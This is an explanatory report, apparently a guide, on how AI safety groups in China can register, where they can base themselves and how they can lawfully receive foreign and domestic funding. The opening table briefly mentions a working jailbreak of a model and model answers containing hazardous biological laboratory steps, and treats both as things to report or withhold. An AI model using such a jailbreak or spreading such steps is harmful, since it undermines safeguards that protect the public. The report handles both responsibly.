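| Scores and a description of the method | No clear restriction if they contain no hazardous detail | Publish or send |
| Names and CVs of the 12 biologists | Personal data, far below the filing threshold | Inform them and obtain consent, or leave them out |
| The working jailbreak | Possibly an unpublished vulnerability | Report it to the developer first; do not send it while unrepaired |
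| Full answers with laboratory steps | Possibly important data or controlled biological technology | Withhold, or get an official answer first |
| Grading software | Export controls only if it uses a listed technology | Check the draft list; ordinary grading code should be free to go |

The full answers carry the most risk. The October draft would ban the export of certain pathogen technologies, and a separate regime for dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses) has applied since December 2024, as CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* notes. Text is not exempt from these controls just because a model wrote it. The legal risk is small if the model only repeated a textbook, because that information is already public. But if it combined scattered papers into a working protocol, the group would be exporting knowledge it hoped to keep from spreading, which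 would be a bad idea even under lenient data laws.

The jailbreak's legal status is less certain, because nobody has established that the vulnerability rules apply to it. Waiting for the developer to respond takes the group some time but removes most of the danger. If the developer never responds, the group can still report that a jailbreak exists and how often it works.

If the London partner is a non-profit and pays for the tests under the contract, it could be a foreign funder under the Overseas NGO Law. The survey rules could apply if the biologists also fill in a questionnaire about their views on AI.

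The two groups can avoid most of these problems if the model's weights are published. The Beijing group sends its scores and a general description of the method, and the partner downloads the model, writes its own questions and runs the test in London, so the hazardous answers never cross the Chinese border. For a model available only through the developer's service, the partner could run its own questions through the API, if the developer's terms allow it.

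## Why do AI safety groups register as companies or set up abroad?

A company needs no professional supervisory unit and can open within days, which makes it the easiest legal form for a small AI safety group in the mainland. But a company pays tax on gifts, cannot appeal to the public for money and cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. A base in Singapore or Hong Kong makes foreign grants easier to receive, but a non-profit based in either place is subject to the Overseas NGO Law once it works in the mainland or pays people there to do so.

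### What a company can do

The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, lets one person set up a limited liability company. Most companies have no minimum capital requirement; the founders choose a figure and have five years to pay it in. If the documents are complete, the market regulator registers the company on the spot or within three working days, which it can extend by another three. It does not check whether the founders are experts, whether a similar body already exists or whether a government department will take responsibility for their work, and any of these checks can delay a non-profit for months.

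Once registered, a company can open a bank account, rent an office, employ people and charge developers for testing their models. It can also set its own salaries, whereas a non-profit that wants tax-exempt status must keep its average pay within twice the average for similar organisations in its area. This limit is a problem for a group that competes with AI developers for engineers.

Companies still face some oversight. A company registers a scope of business and needs separate permits for certain activities, such as surveys for foreign clients. It also publishes an annual report by 30 June each year. The Company Law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, so a group with three Party members does not avoid a Party branch by registering as a company.

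Foreign founders have less freedom because the 2024 national list of restrictions on foreign investment bars them from investing in research institutes in the humanities and social sciences, and in social surveys. A foreigner could probably own a mainland company that tests AI models, but not one that operates as an AI policy institute.

### What it keeps of 1 million yuan

A gift to a company counts as taxable income in the year it arrives. The standard income tax rate is 25% of profit, but almost any AI safety group would qualify for the effective 5% rate available to small companies until the end of 2027. To qualify, a company must have taxable profit of no more than 3 million yuan, no more than 300 staff and assets of no more than 50 million yuan.

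Value-added tax (VAT) applies to services but not to genuine gifts. The standard rate for consulting and research services is 6%. A business with annual sales of up to 5 million yuan can use a simpler system and currently pay 1%. In cities, local surcharges add 12% of the VAT bill, or half that for small companies.

The table shows the result for a company that receives 1 million yuan (about $140,000), including VAT, and spends none of it that year. In the standard case, the company has no VAT on its own purchases to deduct from the VAT it owes.

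| Payment and tax treatment | VAT and surcharges | Income tax | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, small company | 0 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Service fee, small company | 10,495 | 49,475 | 940,030 |
| Gift, standard rates | 0 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Service fee, standard rates | 63,396 | 234,151 | 702,453 |

Most groups would owe much less, because they spend their money on salaries and computing. A small company that receives the 1 million yuan gift and spends 900,000 of it by December has a profit of 100,000 yuan and owes 5,000 yuan in tax. A small company paid in fees may also owe no VAT, because small businesses are exempt in any month when their sales are 100,000 yuan or less. Fees of 1 million yuan a year, paid in equal monthly installments, come to about 83,000 yuan a month.

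When a donor pays can affect a company's tax bill more than the headline rates do. If a donor gives 1 million yuan upfront for two years and the company spends half each year, the 500,000 yuan left after the first year counts as profit and is taxed 25,000 yuan. The company can deduct its second-year loss from later profits, but it gets no refund. A company whose taxable profit exceeds 3 million yuan loses the reduced rate on all of it, so an unspent gift of 4 million yuan would be taxed 1 million. Paying in annual instalments avoids most of this tax.

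Registering as a company also gives technical groups a tax advantage. A company whose main business is research can deduct qualifying research costs twice when it calculates its taxable profit. The rule excludes social science research, so a company that studies AI regulation does not benefit.

A registered non-profit pays no income tax on gifts once the finance and tax authorities have recognised its exemption, though it normally pays tax on service income. A small group that spends money as it arrives would pay only a few thousand yuan more a year if it registered as a company. The effect on donors is larger. If a business with a profit of 10 million yuan gives 1 million to a non-profit on the official list for deductible donations, it saves 250,000 yuan in tax at the standard rate, but it saves nothing if the recipient is registered as a company.

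The Shenzhen company could instead buy a service, such as a safety test of its chatbot, and deduct the fee as an ordinary business expense. The tax rules therefore favour consulting over donations as a source of income for groups registered as companies. This helps groups that have services to sell, but it makes them depend on the developers whose models they should judge impartially.

Raising money from individuals is harder for a company. It may accept an unsolicited gift, but it can't get the public fundraising qualification, so a donation button for the general public on its website would be unlawful. To appeal to the public, it would have to join an appeal run by a qualified charity. Company law also lets the owners take profits as dividends, so a donor who wants the money to stay with the cause has to rely on a contract or on restrictions in the company's articles of association.

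### What "social enterprise" adds

Some companies call themselves social enterprises to show that they have a purpose besides profit. Chinese national law does not define the term, but certification schemes set their own criteria. Shunde, a district of Foshan in southern China, began certifying social enterprises in 2014, and the China Charity Fair in Shenzhen started a nationwide scheme in 2015. Chengdu and Beijing introduced their own in 2018. Certifiers generally look for a stated social mission and income from goods or services, and Chengdu lets certified companies use "social enterprise" in their registered names.

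Certification can bring publicity, training and sometimes a local subsidy. It does not change the national tax rates or allow public fundraising. Some schemes also accept registered non-profits, so a certified group is not necessarily a company.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI has called itself a social enterprise for several years. It was called Concordia Consulting in October 2023, when an Effective Altruism Forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, announced its survey of the field. In 2024 it described itself as a certified social enterprise but did not name the certifier. Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, a short biography of the founder, calls it a "Beijing-based startup". Most recently, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise".

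None of these descriptions gives the registered entity's name or legal form. The old name and the fees it has charged are consistent with a company but don't prove it is one. Anyone with the exact Chinese name could find out from China's public company register, which lists a company's legal representative, capital and penalties.

Tse previously worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on the website of the Singapore AI conference SCAI. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described advising OpenAI in about 2019 on how to release early language models, then returning to Beijing and founding Concordia. Asked whether Concordia was China's equivalent of FAR.AI, Tse said the two had much in common but noted Concordia's role in setting national policy and standards.

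Besides advising officials and AI developers, Concordia organises international forums and has run a fellowship in AI safety. Its work with developers includes the 2026 framework, which had five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and publishes open-weight models. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw such a model after release, so Tse and colleagues recommend acting on pre-release test results at a lower level of risk than for a closed model. They do not list loss of control among the added risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

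In its clearest public statement about money, also from 2024, Concordia said that no government or political group funded it or was affiliated with it. It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore as a possible conflict of interest, and said that none of that work related to the survey it was then publishing. It did not name the companies, give amounts or say whether it received private grants.

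The disclosure shows that an AI safety group in Beijing can earn some income from services, but not that fees cover most of its budget. Concordia also does a good deal of work with no obvious paying customer. Its newsletter archive lists a standalone report on the state of the field, regular policy briefings and a forum in Shanghai with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, all in the summer of 2026. Consulting fees are only one possible source of funding for this work.

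### Two companies that the authorities closed

Registering as a company protects a group only as long as officials accept a company doing that kind of work. They stopped accepting it from two well-known organisations in Beijing.

The Open Constitution Initiative (Gongmeng) was a group of lawyers and scholars registered as a company. It helped families whose children had drunk contaminated milk powder, and it published a report on the causes of the 2008 unrest in Tibet. In July 2009 the Beijing tax authorities demanded about 1.42 million yuan (then $208,000) over unpaid tax on its grants, including money from Yale Law School. Days later, civil affairs officials closed the group's legal research centre because it had never registered as a non-profit. Police detained the group's co-founder, Xu Zhiyong, at the end of July and released him on bail in August.

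The Unirule Institute of Economics lasted much longer. The economist Mao Yushi and several colleagues founded it in 1993 to promote free markets, and it often criticised state-owned companies. The authorities shut down its website in January 2017. In October 2018 they revoked the business licence of its consulting company, reportedly because the company had held events and published articles in the institute's name. Unirule announced its closure in August 2019 and said officials had declared it unregistered and unauthorised.

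In both cases, a group registered as a company looked to officials like an unregistered non-profit. An AI safety group could make the same mistake by registering a consulting company and then presenting itself as the "Beijing Centre for AI Safety Research", with fellows and public seminars. It would be safer to use the company's registered name on its website, contracts and event invitations. The company should also declare every grant to the tax authorities as income, even if the donor considers it charity.

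AI safety groups resemble Gongmeng and Unirule much less in their politics. Gongmeng took up cases against the authorities, and Unirule questioned the state's role in the economy. AI safety groups mostly work on a problem that the Chinese leadership also says it wants to solve, and Concordia helps write official standards. Their legal weaknesses are similar, but officials have far less reason to use those weaknesses against them. That could change for a group that publicly blamed a ministry for an AI accident or organised people harmed by a Chinese company's product, because similar work got Gongmeng into trouble.

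The cases are also poor evidence of how often the authorities penalise companies with a social purpose. They are famous because their founders were prominent and foreign journalists followed them closely. Thousands of ordinary consultancies do research and hold seminars without attracting attention. The two cases do show that the authorities can use routine powers over tax and business licences against a group they have come to distrust, without first proving a political offence.

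### AI Governance Exchange

Some founders prefer to avoid the mainland altogether. From Singapore, AI Governance Exchange set out to connect Chinese and Western AI safety specialists. Its team was Yuanyuan Sun, a former machine-learning engineer, and Jeffery Wang, a former policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing. They had raised no money in the previous year and were living on their savings.

In the spring of 2025, Sun, in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, asked users of the charitable crowdfunding site Manifund for about $5,000 to incorporate. The budget shows what a small offshore entity costs:

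- $2,000 for incorporation and legal advice;
- $1,500 for a nominee director, since every Singapore company needs a director who lives there;
- $1,000 for a company secretary, bookkeeping and help with the first audit;
- $500 for a registered address.

Without a legal entity, the group could not apply for some grants or receive payment for joint projects. The founders chose a company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits in Singapore. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. The founders wanted another $7,000 to $15,000 for a month's work in the city, including an optional $4,000 stipend for each of them.

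In an April 2025 version of the appeal, AI Governance Exchange explained why it was not in China: "Non-profits in China are tightly controlled by government". A later version omits that sentence and describes Singapore as independent of both American and Chinese government control. The founders also decided against fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages a project's money, because they believed it would tie them to the United States. They argued that being based in Singapore would let them do work too sensitive for Chinese organisations such as Concordia.

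By May 2026 the appeal had raised $12,365 of its $20,000 goal, which would pay for incorporation and roughly the cheapest version of the month in Singapore, without stipends. Manifund still listed the project as active, but the text still described incorporation as something the group needed to do and reported no results. Whether the founders set up the company is unconfirmed, though Singapore's official business register would show it.

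Another reason the example is weak evidence about mainland law is that the project depended on being neutral ground. The founders cited Chinese control of non-profits as one consideration, but they might well have chosen Singapore even if registering in Beijing had been easy.

### What a Singapore base can and cannot do

A non-profit in Singapore can receive an American foundation's grant without a filing with the Chinese police, as long as it spends the money outside the mainland. It can employ researchers in Singapore, sign contracts with foreign laboratories and publish without a mainland partner's approval. It can also bring together Chinese and American researchers. Sun's appeal pointed to a machine-learning conference and an alignment workshop in Singapore in April 2025 as a chance for them to meet, since many could not easily visit each other's countries.

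Established organisations see similar advantages in Singapore. The American non-profit FAR.AI announced in a press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, that the city would be its long-term base in Asia. Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event page. Its job advertisement, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, mentions a "growing presence" in Singapore and work with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that develops tools for testing AI. The job requires spending at least half the year in Singapore.

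A group based only in Singapore gives up much of what makes Concordia useful. It has no mainland entity to employ staff in Beijing or sign a contract with a state laboratory, and is less likely to hear early about a draft standard. Chinese developers may hesitate to give a foreign organisation access to an unreleased model, especially since the proposed export controls of October 2026. The few thousand dollars for paperwork also don't cover rent and salaries in an expensive city.

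Setting up abroad also changes the group's status in China. A Singapore non-profit is an overseas NGO even if all its founders are Chinese citizens, so it could not simply pay a colleague a $4,000 stipend for work in Beijing.

AI Governance Exchange wanted to explain the European Union's code of practice for AI models to Chinese developers. Publishing a guide in Chinese on a Singapore website is unlikely to count as activity in the mainland. A two-day course at a developer's office in Hangzhou almost certainly would count, and the group would need a university or another eligible partner to file it. The group could instead invite the developer's staff to Singapore, which carries less legal risk.

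Other Chinese laws can apply to a group in Singapore. The Personal Information Protection Law covers foreign organisations that offer services to people in the mainland or analyse their behaviour, so an online course with students there has to follow it. China's tax law treats a foreign company as resident if its effective management is in China. A company registered in Singapore but run entirely from Beijing could therefore owe Chinese income tax on its worldwide profit.

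The Chinese government has also become less tolerant of technology companies that move to Singapore to distance themselves from China. *How China Block of AI Deal Could Stop 'Singapore-Washing'* (Forster and Kua) describes the practice in connection with Manus, an AI assistant developed by a Chinese start-up that later made Singapore its base. In that case, the government was concerned about a commercial deal over valuable technology, and a non-profit that teaches from published papers has little such technology to transfer. But a group that built advanced testing tools in Beijing would have to check the export rules before moving its team and code to Singapore.

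### Why Hong Kong is no exception

Hong Kong looks like a compromise because it is part of China but has its own company and tax law. A group can register a company limited by guarantee there without a supervisory unit and apply to the Inland Revenue Department for charitable tax exemption. The group can receive foreign grants, and its staff can reach Shenzhen by train in under half an hour.

A Hong Kong non-profit is still subject to the Overseas NGO Law, just as a Californian one is, as Rainbow China found in 2019. A mainland group also cannot avoid the rules by having an American foundation send its grant through Hong Kong. The trade agreement between Hong Kong and the mainland gives Hong Kong businesses easier access to some mainland markets, but non-profits must still register or file.

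Hong Kong is also less neutral than Singapore. Its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, passed in March 2024, punishes the unlawful disclosure of state secrets, which can include information about technology, and creates an offence of external interference. A policy analyst who moved from Beijing to Hong Kong to escape vague secrecy rules would still face some of the same vagueness.

Hong Kong still has practical advantages. Mainland universities and police are used to handling filings for Hong Kong organisations, so a non-profit that wanted to run one workshop a year in Shenzhen might find Hong Kong the most convenient base. A Hong Kong university has an even easier route, because the exemption for exchanges between schools can cover its work with a mainland university. That could easily persuade a researcher to join a university laboratory in Hong Kong rather than found a non-profit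 there.

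## Can foreign money lawfully reach an AI safety group in the mainland?

Yes, but a foreign foundation usually cannot just send the money. The safest ways to provide it are through a project that an eligible Chinese partner files with the police, or as a grant through an overseas NGO that already has a registered mainland office. A Chinese charity argues that a donor with no activity of its own in China needs neither, but most published advice contradicts this.

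Suppose a US foundation wants to give $300,000 (about 2.1 million yuan) over a year to a team of six in Beijing that tests AI models. The team is a company, and the foundation has no office in the mainland.

| Route | Who must agree | Likely time | What the money can pay for | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's own representative office | Supervisory unit and police | 6 to 12 months to register, then the annual plan | Non-profit projects within the office's field and area | Clearly lawful once registered |
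| Temporary activity | Chinese partner, often the body above it, and the police | At least 15 days' notice, after weeks or months of paperwork | The filed project, for up to a year | Clearly lawful |
| University laboratory | The university, which also files with the police | Similar | The laboratory's own research | Clearly lawful if filed |
| Registered intermediary | The intermediary, its supervisory unit and the police | 3 to 4 months per grant at Give2Asia | Projects in the intermediary's approved plan | Clearly lawful |
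| Service contract | The two parties; the bank checks the payment | Weeks | A specified service | Lawful for a commercial customer, disputed for a foundation |
| Equity investment | Market regulator and bank | Weeks or months | The company's business | Lawful for a commercial investor, probably closed to a foundation |
| Fellowship abroad | The host institution and visa officials | Months | Living and research costs abroad | Lawful if the person lives and works abroad, disputed if the person is still in the mainland |

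### Giving through a registered office

If the foundation had its own office, it could fund the team directly. The rule that Chinese partners must be state bodies or registered non-profits applies only to temporary activities, so the law does not stop an office from paying a company for a non-profit project. But the supervisory unit must approve the office's annual plan, and it may well prefer to see the money go to a university or a charity.

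The timing is poor for AI work because several generations of models could come out between planning a grant and making it. If the foundation started in January 2027 and registration took the usual six to twelve months, the grant would probably go into the plan for 2028. The Conference Board's *China Granting Made Easy* warns that donors who give through an office must know what to fund a full year ahead. The office can change its plan mid-year only in special circumstances. Few foundations would open an office for one grant of this size anyway.

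The foundation can avoid most of this by using an intermediary that already has an office. It would give the $300,000 to Give2Asia, an American charity that coordinates donations to China, and Give2Asia would make the grant. After the law's first year, Give2Asia judged that working with a registered office was the least burdensome route for grant-makers. Give2Asia offers this service, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for a foundation making a single grant. The foundation should first ask whether Give2Asia's registered field covers the testing of AI models, and whether its supervisory unit would accept a company as the recipient.

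### Filing the project with a Chinese partner

The team cannot file the project itself, because a company is not an eligible partner. It needs a public university, a registered research institute or a similar body to file it. China Development Brief's *Practical Guide to the ONGO Law (Registration and Filing)*, a translation of 2017 advice from Beijing Normal University's charity law centre, describes some of the paperwork. A notary and the authorities must authenticate the proof that the foundation legally exists. The foundation must state separately where the money comes from, even if the agreement already says so. The approval letter from the body above the Chinese partner must carry a seal for activities involving foreigners.

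In 2017 an American organisation had to take its documents to a notary, state officials, the State Department and a Chinese consulate in turn. China joined the Apostille Convention in November 2023, so a single certificate from the US state's authorities now generally replaces the steps after the notary. The foundation needs to submit its original documents only once a year, however many projects it files.

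A year-long grant would look ordinary to the police, since ICNL's *FAQ* found that about a third of the activities filed between January and November 2017 lasted 11 or 12 months. The foundation could also hope to keep funding the work after that. ChinaFile's *New Analysis on Temporary Activity 'Renewals'* (2019) found that organisations could file for the same work year after year, although it had no information on refusals. Under the Beijing Normal University guidance, the Chinese partner must make a separate filing for each overseas NGO that contributes money.

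The $300,000 goes into the partner's account, and the partner can use it to buy computing, hire the six researchers as project staff or pay their company to run the tests. Paying the company is the riskiest option, because overseas NGOs may not fund profit-making activities. Ideally, the agreement would name the company, describe its role and set its fee close to cost, so that the police learn about the arrangement from the filing rather than from the accounts. The partner may also want a share for overheads. If it kept 10%, the team would lose $30,000.

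A team registered as a social service institution could act as its own partner, though ICNL says Chinese social organisations must seek approval for foreign donations.

### Funding a university laboratory

The foundation might fund a university laboratory that does similar tests. The university would then be both the partner and the recipient, and its rules would determine how much could go on salaries and computing. Tsinghua and Peking University may approve their own cooperation with overseas NGOs without asking the Ministry of Education, according to China Development Brief. Peking University's research office includes the National People's Congress's text of the law in its guidance on managing international science projects, so its staff probably know the procedure. The independent team would get nothing, however, unless the laboratory hired its members or paid it for part of the work.

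The foundation could instead give the money to an American university for joint research with one in Beijing, and the academic exemption could cover the exchange between the two universities. However, China Briefing's *Key Accounting and Compliance Considerations for NGOs in China* (2025) notes that the exemption's main terms are still undefined. The American university would need a real part in the research, because if it only forwarded the money, the police could easily see it as a cover for the foundation. It could not safely forward the money to the six-person team either. Soon after the law passed, the blog NGOs in China (2016) found it unclear whether the exemption covered a US university's relationship even with a registered Chinese non-profit.

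### Can the foundation simply send the money?

The China Biodiversity Conservation and Green Development Foundation (CBCGDF), a Chinese environmental charity, argues that some foreign donors do not need to open an office or make a filing. Its *Is it Illegal for the Nobel Foundation to Award Nobel Prizes* (2023), an account of a session with lawyers on the Overseas NGO Law, discusses whether a Chinese scientist could lawfully receive the prize. The session took place in June 2023, while the legislature was revising the Charity Law. According to the German Marshall Fund, CBCGDF publicly proposed a clause in February 2024 that would let Chinese non-profits accept money from foreign organisations that do not operate in China.

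Its argument depends on three premises:

1. The Overseas NGO Law applies only to overseas NGOs' activities in the mainland.
2. A donor that merely sends money from abroad carries out no activity in the mainland.
3. Article 32, which restricts what people in the mainland may accept, covers only money from organisations to which the law applies.

If all three are true, the Beijing team may take the $300,000 directly. The first is close to the wording of Article 2, although ICNL reports that some police bureaus have stretched the law to cover work outside the mainland.

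The second premise is much weaker. Article 9 forbids an overseas NGO that has neither an office nor a filing from carrying out activities in the mainland, and separately forbids it from financing anyone else's activities there. Article 46 also lists this financing as a separate violation. These clauses would add little if the law did not cover paying for work from abroad.

The third premise depends on how one reads a sentence in Article 32. In China Law Translate's English version, people in the mainland must not accept funding "to carry out foreign NGOs' activities". On that reading, a team that designed its own tests is not carrying out the foundation's activities and may accept its money. The Chinese wording can also mean that people may not accept the funding at all. Even if CBCGDF is right about Article 32, the foundation would still have to comply with Article 9, which applies whether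 or not the activities are the donor's own.

Most published advice treats the funding itself as an activity. ChinaFile's *Are foreign NGO donations to domestic Chinese organizations subject to the Foreign NGO Law?* answers "Yes", relying on the Beijing Normal University guidance. ICNL's definition of a temporary activity includes a "funding activity", and NGOs in China thought both seed money and continuing support would most likely count. According to ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs*, officials familiar with how the law worked in practice mentioned three factors that may decide whether something is a temporary activity. The first was whether the foreign NGO provides funding.

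The police in Garze seem to have taken the same view in 2021, when they penalised Nying-Jey Projects. ChinaFile reports that the charity described its work there as financial support for education and medical care, while Global Times called the scheme an illegal sponsorship programme. The charity may also have had people working there, so the case does not prove that a bank transfer alone is enough.

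This evidence does not settle what the law requires. According to ChinaFile, the Ministry of Public Security has issued no formal written guidance on donations to Chinese organisations, and the university's guide states that it has no legal force. But the revised Charity Law did not help CBCGDF, because it encourages international charitable exchange only if the exchange complies with the Overseas NGO Law. ICNL takes this to mean that a foreign non-profit needs an office or a filing before it donates.

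The stricter reading is much more persuasive for the Beijing team, because the foundation would be paying for particular work in the mainland. CBCGDF's argument is strongest for the Nobel Prize. A laureate has already done the work and may spend the money on anything, so the prize finances no activity in China. The US foundation could not safely award the team a $300,000 "prize" on the understanding that the money would pay for next year's tests, because Article 9 also bans disguised funding.

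### Have the police confiscated grants?

A German Marshall Fund essay urging Beijing to welcome foreign NGOs back says that foreign money has been confiscated, but it mentions this only in part of one sentence and gives no date, place or source. It also calls the confiscations unlawful, which assumes that CBCGDF has read the law correctly. Under the stricter reading, Article 46 lets the police confiscate money from a recipient who knowingly took it from an overseas NGO with no office or filing.

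The three known penalties neither confirm nor refute the claim. One was a detention and another was a warning. The third, against Asia Catalyst, might have involved money, but ChinaFile's *Chinese Government Says it Has 'Punished' U.S. NGO under the Foreign NGO Law* (2019) reports that the Foreign Ministry gave no details and the organisation declined to comment.

A Chinese group whose grant was quietly confiscated would have little to gain from telling a journalist, so such cases would be easy to miss. The claim is plausible and the risk is worth taking seriously, but there is no good evidence of how often confiscation happens.

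### When is a service contract a disguised grant?

The foundation could instead hire the team to test ten models for $300,000, but Articles 9 and 32 cover commissions as well as grants. Read literally, they would stop an overseas NGO without an office or a filing from commissioning anyone in the mainland to do anything there. The police are unlikely to apply them to a foreign charity that pays someone in Beijing to translate a leaflet, so enforcement probably depends largely on the contract's real purpose.

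A contract looks like a purchase if the team sells the same service to other customers, charges them similar prices and receives payment when it delivers a specified report. It looks like a grant if the foundation pays in advance, covers the team's costs whatever they turn out to be, lets the team choose its own research and makes the results public. A single contract that supplied the team's whole annual budget would be hard to present as a purchase.

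An American AI company that wants to know how its model performs in Chinese can buy the tests without a police filing, because a company is not an overseas NGO.

There is limited official support for the foundation paying through a company. At a question-and-answer session in 2016, the Ministry of Public Security told companies' charitable foundations not to pay Chinese organisations directly for social responsibility programmes, according to a blog summary that ChinaFile cites. They were to transfer the money to an affiliated or contracted company offshore, which would then fund the Chinese partner. An independent foundation that created a company just to pay the Beijing team would be relying on a ten-year-old spoken answer meant for corporate foundations.

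Even a genuine contract can get a group into trouble with the authorities if the work is sensitive. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Metal Research posted a security notice about a Shenzhen consultancy that checked suppliers for foreign companies. An overseas NGO hired the firm and gradually asked for more specific information about forced labour in Xinjiang. According to the notice, the firm's head realised that the client wanted material to support sanctions but continued for the money. The authorities treated the case as a threat to national security. Testing a chatbot is far less sensitive, but a foundation that kept asking how a developer worked with the Chinese military could put the team it funded in a similar position.

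### Investing in the team's company

A commercial investor could buy a $300,000 stake in the team's company without involving the police, as long as the company tests models and does not operate as a policy institute. The company would register its new shareholder with the market regulator, and its bank would register the foreign investment before the company used the money. The company could then spend it on anything within its business scope, including salaries. The founders would give up part of their ownership, and perhaps some independence, to an investor who may expect a profit.

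The foundation would find this harder. The Overseas NGO Law bars it from profit-making activities in the mainland, and buying shares in a company fits that description fairly well. Large foundations hold Chinese shares in their endowments, so the ban is unlikely to cover every passive investment. But a stake bought to support the team's work would look like an activity of the foundation that no Chinese partner had filed.

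### Paying a researcher abroad

The money could also fund two or three team members for a year at a university abroad, for example in Toronto. If the university employs them there and pays their salaries into Canadian accounts, the work and the money stay outside the mainland, and the Overseas NGO Law should not apply.

The law is less clear when the foundation pays someone who is still in Beijing. ChinaFile's *Can a foreign NGO without a representative office give money to individuals in China?* concludes that direct grants to individuals do not appear lawful without a Chinese partner, even for travel to a workshop abroad. It relies on Article 22, which bars individuals from receiving project money that has not passed through a partner's account. ICNL says only that the law could cover such payments. The foundation can avoid the question by asking the host university to book the flights.

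A fellowship helps the researchers more than the team because it cannot pay for computing in Beijing. If a fellow sent part of the stipend home to fund the team's tests, the lawful payment could become disguised funding.

### Getting the money through a Chinese bank

Even after police approval, an overseas donation must meet currency rules before the team can receive it in yuan. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which controls currency entering and leaving China, has had special rules for donations since March 2010. These rules require overseas donations to go into dedicated foreign-exchange accounts (Leonzon, 2010, *China Tightens Rules on Foreign Donations to Local NGOs*). The administration said it wanted to make donations easier to receive, but some groups said they could hardly access their money, according to *New Foreign Exchange Rules May Pose Difficulties for Chinese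 NGOs* (2010), a report by the CECC, a US government commission on China.

The rules are especially awkward for non-profit groups that have registered as companies. To receive a gift from a foreign non-profit, a company must give its bank a notarised agreement that states the purpose of the money, along with proof that the donor is legally registered abroad. A gift from a foreign company or individual falls under the rules for investment and debt. ICNL still listed the donation rules in 2026, but the administration has since revised its general guidance on everyday foreign payments, so the team should ask its bank which documents it now requires. These may well include the police filing.

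A service fee needs only a contract and an invoice, but calling the $300,000 grant a fee when it is really a gift would be a false declaration to the bank, in addition to any breach of the Overseas NGO Law. Sending the grant through six people's personal accounts would also be unlawful. Each Chinese citizen can convert $50,000 of foreign currency a year without much paperwork, but the currency rules forbid splitting a payment to stay under that limit. Article 22 of the Overseas NGO Law also forbids payments for a foreign NGO's project outside the approved accounts.

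### What American law requires of the foundation

US tax law allows a private foundation to fund foreign organisations, including companies, if the money serves a charitable purpose. The foundation can give fairly freely to an organisation that qualifies as the equivalent of an American public charity. A Chinese university might qualify, but a company could not. To fund the Beijing team, the foundation would have to follow a procedure called expenditure responsibility. It would investigate the team beforehand, sign an agreement that limits what the money is for, and require the team to keep the money in a separate fund. The team would report on its spending, and the foundation would report the grant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

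A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20% of the grant, or $60,000 in this example. A manager who knowingly approved the payment can owe up to $10,000 personally. The steps are not unusual for a large foundation, and the written agreement and separate accounts overlap with what the Chinese police want to see. But the team's reports must also comply with China's data laws. A grant to Give2Asia avoids the procedure because Give2Asia is an American public charity, but only if Give2Asia really decides how to use the money. If a private foundation pays for fellowships directly, the IRS normally has to approve its selection procedure first.

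Trade restrictions matter more for the choice of partner. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive certain American goods, software and technology without a licence. The department added Zhipu (now Z.AI) in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of AI two months later. The list does not prohibit gifts of money, so the foundation could pay for tests of Z.AI's public models. It would need legal advice before sending controlled software to either organisation or buying advanced chips for a project that either hosted. Treasury sanctions can prohibit the payment itself, so the foundation should check every recipient and partner against the Treasury's sanctions list as well as the Entity List.

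Equity investments face further rules that do not apply to ordinary grants. Since January 2025, Americans have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese AI companies and have been barred from making others. The rules cover companies that train very large models, which the team does not do, but also companies that develop AI systems for certain uses, such as breaking into computer networks to test their security. An American who invested in a team that built an AI hacking agent for its tests might have to notify the Treasury.

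The foundation must also consider how the grant would look in Washington. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation of two Chinese laboratories that had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. It criticised Western universities for helping to develop technology useful for surveillance, and objected that Chinese laboratories escape checks because they rarely appear as direct grant recipients. The money came from governments, and neither laboratory is an AI safety group. (One is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Lab.) But a critic could easily make the same complaint about a foundation whose university partner also worked with the police.

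Nonprofit Quarterly's *The United States Labels Nonprofits as Foreign Threats* describes congressional committees questioning non-profit leaders about foreign influence. That scrutiny mostly concerns money and influence coming into the United States, but an American foundation that gives millions of dollars a year at home may still decide that one grant in Beijing is not worth the legal fees and possible scrutiny.

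### Published grants

No grant from an AI safety funder to a mainland recipient has been confirmed. Concordia AI has disclosed consulting fees but has not said whether it receives private grants. CMLKevin and Sun have asked for donations, but that does not show they received any from abroad.

Two good places to look for foreign grants are American foundations' tax returns and the Ministry of Public Security's list of temporary activities. Private foundations in the US must name their grant recipients in public annual returns, and the Ministry's list names the overseas NGO and its Chinese partner. Either search could miss a grant that went through an intermediary, because the foundation's return would show only a gift to an American charity. The charity's own public return might show only the amount sent to "East Asia and the Pacific".

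## Who inside China pays for AI safety work?

Inside China, the money for AI safety work comes mostly from the state and the AI companies. The state pays through universities and state-backed laboratories, and the companies employ their own safety staff. There is no confirmed grant from a mainland foundation to an independent AI safety group. Such a group can sell services or attach itself to a larger institution, but the institution may provide contacts and official cover without any money.

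### State grants and subsidies

No total for China's spending on AI safety appears to be public, partly because much state support is ordinary university spending. Professors' salaries and doctoral students' stipends support the field but don't appear in any budget as "AI safety". Since most of the key research groups are at universities, this may well be the largest source of funding. Concordia AI's newsletter, which covered safety funding on 15 October 2026, is a good place to look for new figures.

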